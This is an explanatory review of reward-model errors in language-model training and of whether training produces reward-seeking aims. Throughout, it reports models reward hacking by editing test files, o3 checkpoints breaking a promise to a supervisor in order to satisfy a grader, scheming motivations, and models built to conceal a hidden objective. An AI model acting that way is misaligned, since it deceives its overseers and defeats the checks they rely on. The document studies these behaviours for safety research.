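A bias in one small part of training can spread well beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why models in the GPT-5 series increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

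GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of "goblin", which were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's staff then audited the rewards by comparing the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other outputs for the same task. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was within each task, the difference can't be due to creatures appearing more often in high-scoring tasks. But the words may not account for the whole difference, since an answer that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways.

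OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions had doubled from 1 in 50 Nerdy answers to 1 in 25, they would also have roughly doubled in other answers, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to others. The reweighting formula leaves out this effect.

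Some of the outputs then became training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. OpenAI found many answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

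OpenAI's account does not separate how much of this last increase came from reused answers and how much from rewards. Roe and colleagues found that imitation alone usually preserves a trait or weakens it. When they repeatedly trained models to imitate their predecessors' answers, traits given enough data could last for at least 20 rounds, but growth was rare and fragile. In one case, a trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded when it had learned from 26. In similar experiments with free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Reused answers could therefore more easily explain why the goblins persisted from one model to the next than why they became more common, although these experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training.

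### Models that judge their own answers

New comparisons from people or a gold model bring in outside information, but a policy that grades its own answers may reward the mistakes it already tends to judge correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem without showing its reasoning, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Preference training favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected.

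After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a five-round test, acceptance levelled off at around 90% and accuracy stayed roughly flat. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct one, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's scores did not become inflated.

Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the judge becoming more lenient can't fully explain the change. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, also accepted more of the wrong answers after training (65%) than before (44%).

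The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou expresses the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy as

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. Accuracy was 21% before training, so the limit was 79 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 84% and the gap reached 8.6 points, below the limit of 16.4.

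Having the judge solve each problem independently helped much more than adding judges. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution while checking. When this stricter judge provided the reward, the rate of accepted wrong answers stayed at zero throughout training. A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge could solve about 93% of the relevant problems, so the protection would be weaker on problems that were too hard for it.

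Self-judging can work reasonably well in other settings. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgements did nearly as well on four benchmarks of open-ended questions as when it was trained with much larger judges. Whether self-judging works well depends partly on what the policy knows at the start.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why errors can build up, using a simple reward derived from the policy's own answers. The policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Each round of training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of that answer by a fixed factor, exp(b). If 60% of the answers agree at the start and b is 0.5, the share rises to 71%, 80%, 87% and 92% over four rounds. This happens whether the most common answer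 is right or wrong.

He and colleagues prove that the policy eventually gives only the initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays the most common and that each update increases its share. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

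A different self-derived reward can make confidence grow even faster. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a policy whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer, with the latest policy as the reference in each round. Under the reweighting formula, the new policy is then proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + b)

A constant bias adds the same amount to the log-odds every round, but this reward multiplies them by 1 + b. If two answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40% and b is 0.5, the odds between them grow from 1.5 to about 8 after four rounds and 33,000 after eight. With the majority reward, they would reach only about 82 after eight rounds.

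Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training can overcome a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks exponentially. "Poor" here means uncertain, in that the model assigns low probability to its own most likely answer. A model that grew more certain of a wrong answer would therefore also count as a success.

These rewards often help at first. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority reward, and it initially did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning delayed the decline to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it. Training on small datasets avoided it, and making the model more confident in wrong answers to some problems could even help it solve others. In tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one, rewards based on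 checking produced sustained improvement.

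## Does the model acquire only habits, or new aims?

Training against a flawed reward can give a policy a habit, such as agreeing with users, or an aim, such as getting a high score from whatever is grading it. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that some heavily trained models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is more than a habit. But most of this evidence comes from coding tasks with automatic tests or from models that researchers built to misbehave, so we can conclude less about policies trained against learned reward models.

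### Does reward become the goal?

A policy can be very good at earning reward without pursuing it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this is the normal outcome, because reward only determines which of a policy's internal computations reinforcement learning strengthens. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) borrows Turner's example of an AI that picks up rubbish. If picking it up earns reward, training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as a rule that moves a robot's arm when rubbish appears in front of its camera, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

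Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose a robot earns reward by reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there. A robot that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but few people make that their main goal.

The argument is weaker for language models. A robot that starts out knowing nothing has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has already learned about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will probably check for, and scores better as a result, training will strengthen that reasoning too. Turner has since accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that mainly pursues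 the reward signal for its own sake.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue more generally that training strengthens a motivation if it leads to actions that earn high reward, whatever its goal. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests will earn less than one that also passes faulty tests and produces output the reward model scores highly.

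An AI could earn the maximum reward with any of several very different motivations. To tell some of them apart, developers could credibly offer the AI a high reward for a harmful answer, while planning to train away the tendency to give such answers before releasing it. The table extends this idea to the other motivations Mallen and Shlegeris discuss.

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | Likely response to the offer |
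|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It aims directly at what training reinforces | Accepts |
| Influence-seeking, which aims to keep its own influence over the AI's behaviour | High reward preserves its influence | Refuses, so that the developers have no reason to remove it |
| Scheming, which seeks influence in order to achieve some other long-term goal | High reward preserves its influence | Probably refuses, for the same reason |
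| A patchwork of narrow motivations and habits | Each part earns reward in its own kind of task | Depends on which part the offer triggers |
| Doing what the developers intend | It earns high reward wherever the reward is accurate | Refuses |

An AI that refuses the offer could therefore have the intended motivation or one of the most dangerous ones.

### How reward errors favour one motivation over another

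Whenever the reward is flawed, the intended motivation earns less of it than reward-seeking does. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to the answer the developers want on 95% of prompts, and on the other 5% it scores a different answer 1 point higher. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer will earn an average of 0.05 more per prompt than one that does what the developers intend. If a single parameter in the policy set how often each motivation guided its answers, training would push that parameter towards reward-seeking in proportion to this 0.05 difference.

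Fully correcting the reward model would remove this advantage, but it would not push the policy back towards the intended motivation, because both motivations would then earn the same reward. A brief period of training on a flawed reward could therefore have a lasting effect on motivation, even if the behaviour it produced soon disappeared.

Habits can earn as much extra reward as a general aim when a single reward model has only a few stable biases. If its only bias is towards agreement, a policy that has learned to agree gains nothing more by reasoning about its grader. A general aim has an advantage when the policy meets new kinds of tasks for which it has no suitable habit but can work out what the grader will reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect training on varied tasks to favour general motivations for this reason. But they point out that developers may use only a handful of reward functions,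 in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

Which motivations a model acquires also depends on how easily training can find them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra steps of reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has to work out that earning reward now will serve its goal later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this kind of analysis has an important gap, because it ignores how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them. The analysis can identify motivations that would do well in training, but experiments are needed to show which ones a model has.

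### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

When the grader rewards the answers the developers want, a reward-seeking policy and one with the intended motivation give the same answers, so an observer can't tell them apart by trying more prompts of this kind. Adding training examples in which reward-seeking would lead to a bad answer may not help. If the grader marks those answers down, a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts this will avoid them and earn full reward.

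Bad behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of a model's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grader to earn a high score. A coding model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests is reward hacking, but it could be following a narrow rule learned in training rather than seeking reward.

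Some models write about their graders while reasoning. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved partway through training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of attempts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

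Written reasoning is still an unreliable measure. A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, and its reasoning often doesn't match its final action. A phrase such as "to get a high reward" could also loosely mean "to do well". Measurements inside a model can reveal more. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests thoughts about the grader helped produce the rewarded behaviour.

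The simplest experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.5, the model concluded that the researchers were checking whether it would side with the user, and it sided with the user. A reward-seeking model could respond the same way if it believed the real grader rewarded loyalty to users.

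### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos, that presented a false claim as fact. One set might describe how OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The documents described only what the grader rewarded. If they had shown AI models writing comprehensions, the model might have just imitated them.

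Teaching a single belief was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may assume that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

The researchers therefore taught the model about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, while another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, split equally between the two parties. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

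grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the users prefer them

The gap is zero if the model ignores both the grader and the users, even if it uses comprehensions 90% of the time. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader more than with the users, and negative if it sides with the users more.

Most of the comparisons subtract log-odds rather than raw shares, so that a gap doesn't look small merely because a model already uses a feature nearly always or almost never. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 98% to 98.7% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, so they count about equally.

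To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points when its documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version being weakly trained, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The method therefore seems better at measuring how a model has changed than at establishing which party it favours overall.

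### More reinforcement learning, more attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two opposite beliefs. The style features, such as single or double quotation marks, have no right answer, so a general improvement in programming would not favour either party.

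On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, because better absorption should have affected all the parties. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent.

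The most striking result came from a programming task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. Its last column gives the share of all choices that followed the grader, counting both copies equally.

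| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Choices that followed the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 58% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 89% |

A model whose behaviour did not depend on these beliefs would follow the grader in 50% of choices. The change in belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. On a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

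The model seems to have combined a new fact about the grader with an existing tendency to do what the grader rewards. In one attempt, it recalled that the leadership treats dishonesty as a failure, reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. A fixed habit of finishing tasks cannot explain these results, because it would have led both copies to break the promise equally often. A fixed habit of honesty cannot explain them either.

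The experiment does not show why the model cares about the grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that today's models probably value approval for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris consider that less dangerous, because such a model would probably behave in use much as it did in training, while a model protecting another goal (a schemer) would try to gain power.

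The evidence also comes from one training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also affected honesty in ways that had nothing to do with the grader. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. This could distort the percentages for each copy, but it doesn't easily explain why the difference between the copies grew so much during training.

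### Reward hackers and the Olmo result

If exploiting a grader can lead a model to seek reward, models that learned to cheat in training should have larger grader gaps. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models from Redwood Research, which had rewarded the models when their programs passed tests, without checking how they passed. Both had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

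The documents never mentioned editing test files, and the measured behaviour was a harmless choice of style, so learning to cheat on tests had made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. The effect varied greatly between models. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports later applying the method to another model, Olmo 3, without finding the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks supply the reward.

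This result could mean that RLVR affected Olmo's motivation much less than o3's, or that the documents did not change Olmo's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. In their experiments, models that could state the new facts when asked did not always use them in a task. The Olmo result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

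A model can be aware that it is being tested without seeking reward. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article by the o3 researchers, explains that a model may notice a grader and then ignore it, or even act against the grader's preferences.

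### A model that learned about reward-model biases

In a 2025 experiment that bears more directly on learned reward models, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

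Separate habits would probably not spread in this way. Suppose the documents explain that reward models favour both apologies and bold text, but the training rewards only apologies. A policy that had only learned to apologise would have no reason to use more bold text, whereas one that aimed for high reward-model scores would use both, because it had learned from the documents that both raise the score.

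Documents can change a model's behaviour even when they contain no examples to imitate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which they trained Claude models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack. The models became more or less likely to reward hack, depending on the documents. Some of the exploitation in the experiment by Marks and colleagues may therefore have come from training on documents about biases, not from an aim that the later training created.

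The researchers deliberately created a model with a hidden objective so that four teams could practise finding it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a similar model that exploits reward-model biases and conceals this. These models show that a language model can pursue the preferences of reward models as a general aim. How often ordinary training produces that aim remains unclear, because it rarely includes documents about the reward model's errors followed by practice in exploiting them. Exposure to such documents is not wholly artificial, though, since an ordinary language model's training data may include published research on reward models' preference for length or flattery.

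### When learned cheating spreads

A policy might also acquire broader bad aims without reasoning about the grader. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's real reinforcement learning, in which the models could cheat the tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom's summary of the result, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, is that the models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody rewards the wider misbehaviour directly.

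One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. Rewarding it for cheating then reinforces a general willingness to act against the developers' wishes, which can guide its choices in other settings. The spread has limits, however, because the model's motivation can depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one of Anthropic's models as caring about reward hacking when it was writing code but behaving well in ordinary conversation.

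MacDiarmid and colleagues found that changing the training prompt could limit how far the effects of learning to cheat spread. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still learn to cheat, but because it is now following instructions when it does so, the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. This is good evidence that the wider effects of a rewarded behaviour depend on what the behaviour means in context as well as on how much reward it earns.

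Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy, citing later work in which models trained with it still generalised badly. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that became misaligned as it learned to cheat. But the version trained with a prompt that asked it to cheat had the highest average rate of misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. Golechha and colleagues say this part of their experiment was too noisy for a firm conclusion, since most rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

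Cheating can also spread from one kind of exploit to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checkers, from ones that accept any program containing a particular comment to ones that let a program alter the expected answers. After fine-tuning on some exploits, models from the gpt-oss family became significantly better at finding others, whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat. This could reflect a new aim or a general skill at spotting weak checkers.

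### Good traits can spread too

Training can spread desirable behaviour in a similar way. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had used reinforcement learning in realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and openness about the model's own reasoning. The trained models improved on scenarios like those in training and on several other tests of alignment.

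Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public models and their own scenarios, because OpenAI had not released its training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on about 51,000 answers. The model improved on general alignment tests and in subject areas left out of training, and asking it to play a harmful character was less likely to make it misbehave. The effects were much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

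The spread of good traits is encouraging, but it doesn't show what motivates the model. A model rewarded for truthfulness might come to value truth, or it might learn that graders reward truthfulness. Either model would do better on alignment tests, and the two might differ only when no grader seemed to be present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that alignment training could change a reward-seeking model's beliefs about graders without changing its values. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence for this concern from previous work on training models not to scheme, where the improvement generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

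These experiments are more directly relevant to learned reward models than the coding studies are, because a judge has to score traits such as candour, and the judge's biases could spread along with the traits. For example, if a judge mistakes humble wording for honesty about uncertainty, the policy might learn to sound humble in every kind of conversation without becoming more honest.

### From automatic tests to learned reward models

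Three differences make it uncertain how far the coding results apply to policies trained against learned reward models. The first is how easily the policy can tell what earns reward. A programming task often includes tests or implies that they exist, so reasoning about them raises reward immediately. A reward model's tendency to score agreement highly does not appear in the prompt, and the policy can learn to exploit it gradually by trial and error without ever representing that tendency, which favours habits over reward-seeking.

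Cheating on tests is also a more obvious violation than most exploitation of reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of reward hacking. The lowest is exaggerating surface features such as length, politeness and agreement, which is typical of training against learned reward models. The highest is tampering with tests, tools or records. If cheating leads to wider misbehaviour because the model has learned to defy its developers, exaggerating a surface feature should do so less, because adding a compliment to an answer is not an act of defiance. The creature words in OpenAI's models fit this pattern, since OpenAI reported that the verbal tic spread but did not report wider misbehaviour.

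Wang and colleagues suggest that policies may progress from the lower levels to the higher ones as they learn that satisfying the grader is easier than doing the task. That is possible, but the best evidence comes from models that had begun by cheating on tests. It doesn't show that a policy trained only on a mildly biased reward model would progress the same way.

The difference between the graders matters less than it used to, because developers now often train the same model on both kinds of grader. A policy that became reward-seeking while learning to program might carry that aim into conversation and exploit the reward model's errors there. However, Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking can depend on context, and they measured it only in coding tasks and in agent scenarios that tested honesty.

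Their method could be adapted to conversation. Researchers could teach one copy of a chat model that its reward model favours agreement while users want frank advice, teach another copy the reverse, and then ask both to assess the same flawed business plans. If the model had only a habit of agreeing, both copies would endorse the plans about equally often. If it sought reward, the first copy would endorse them more often, and if it wanted to give users what they asked for, the second copy would.

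## How are a reward model's errors measured?

Nobody can observe true reward directly, so every way of measuring a reward model's errors needs a substitute for it, such as human labels, answers that a program can check, or a second reward model. The most common measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the reward model gets right. It is a good guide to how well a reward model will pick the best of several answers, but a much weaker one to what a policy will learn from the scores. Other methods detect some of the errors that ranking accuracy misses, but they usually require more resources.

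### What a benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers for comparing reward models. Its answers form the audit distribution, which may differ greatly from the outputs a trained policy will produce. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen requests from real users. In five of its six areas, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer highest, which random scoring would do 25% of the time.

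| Area | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Score of the leading reward model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | They contain factual errors, some of them planted | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | They break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | They reach the wrong result | 77.6% |
| Safety | They comply with a request that the assistant should decline | 96.7% |
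| Focus | They are off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4% |
| Ties | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2% |

The ties area also tests the size of the gaps between scores. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it gave "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, both right answers would rank above the wrong one, but training would favour "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown".

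The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across the six areas. Scores have changed little since. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 82.9% for the same method with a 122-billion-parameter one. In October 2026, *RM-OPD* (2026) still included RewardBench 2 among eight test suites. Newer benchmarks cover narrower areas, such as legal answers in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) and computer use in *OSReward* (2026), which tests 27 model judges.

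Some researchers split each RewardBench 2 question into three separate pairs, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. This gives much higher scores, which can't be compared with scores in the original format. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model that scored the right answer higher in 93% of pairs would score it above all three wrong answers only about 80% of the time.

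### How well do the scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test 113 reward models, having each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is unsurprising, because the benchmark and best-of-N sampling both depend only on which answer scores highest.

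Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, which had averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before training. Very low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than these because they came from a different family of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own models with a top reward model's recipe rather than using the top reward model itself.

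Other studies also found that the link is weak. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can account for individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some mistakes that training is unlikely to amplify, usually does better than ordinary accuracy, but not by enough to decide which reward model to use.

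### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Ranking accuracy counts mistakes without considering where they fall. Imagine ten answers, numbered from 1 (the best) to 10 (the worst), and two reward models that rank them from the highest score to the lowest:

- Reward model A: 1, 2, 3, 7, 6, 5, 4, 10, 9, 8
- Reward model B: 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Two reward models can have the same accuracy on pairs of answers even though one gives its highest score to the best answer and the other to the worst. For example, ten answers, numbered from best to worst, make 45 pairs. Reward model A reverses the order of answers 4 to 7, which gets six pairs wrong, and of answers 8 to 10, which gets three more wrong. Reward model B only moves the worst answer to the top, which gets that answer's nine pairs wrong. Both models rank 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

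The difference grows as selection gets stronger. The table covers the case where a policy gives each answer equally often and the reward model picks the best of N samples.

| N | Average place of the answer picked by A | Average place of the answer picked by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 8.4 |

Reward model B improves the results at N = 2 but makes them much worse at N = 16, the same rise and fall as in overoptimisation. A developer who knew only that both models were 80% accurate could not have predicted this.

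### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A similar failure occurs with real model judges. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

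Lai and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reasons. In one example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the reply uses a bulleted list. The benchmark counts this verdict as correct, yet a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

To measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the judges they used for training, the trained policy's performance had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were correct for a sound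 reason, and 0.38 with accuracy alone.

Training a judge for accuracy can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

The 0.92 correlation comes from only a few judges and one starting policy, so it may not hold for other judges or policies. The check also favours judges whose explanations resemble Gemini's, and a judge's written explanation may not be what determined its verdict. The check can't be used on reward models that return only a number, because they give no explanation.

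### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor source of training rewards. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy. But under policy gradient training, the good answer's logit initially grows 50 times more slowly with the second model, at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

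Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. The time training needs to raise true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reward variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the policy's outputs to a prompt. It is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer with the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would give it the same variance as the first, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a reward model separates this policy's likely outputs less well than other reward models do.

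They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a gold reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own outputs and some between answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
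|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

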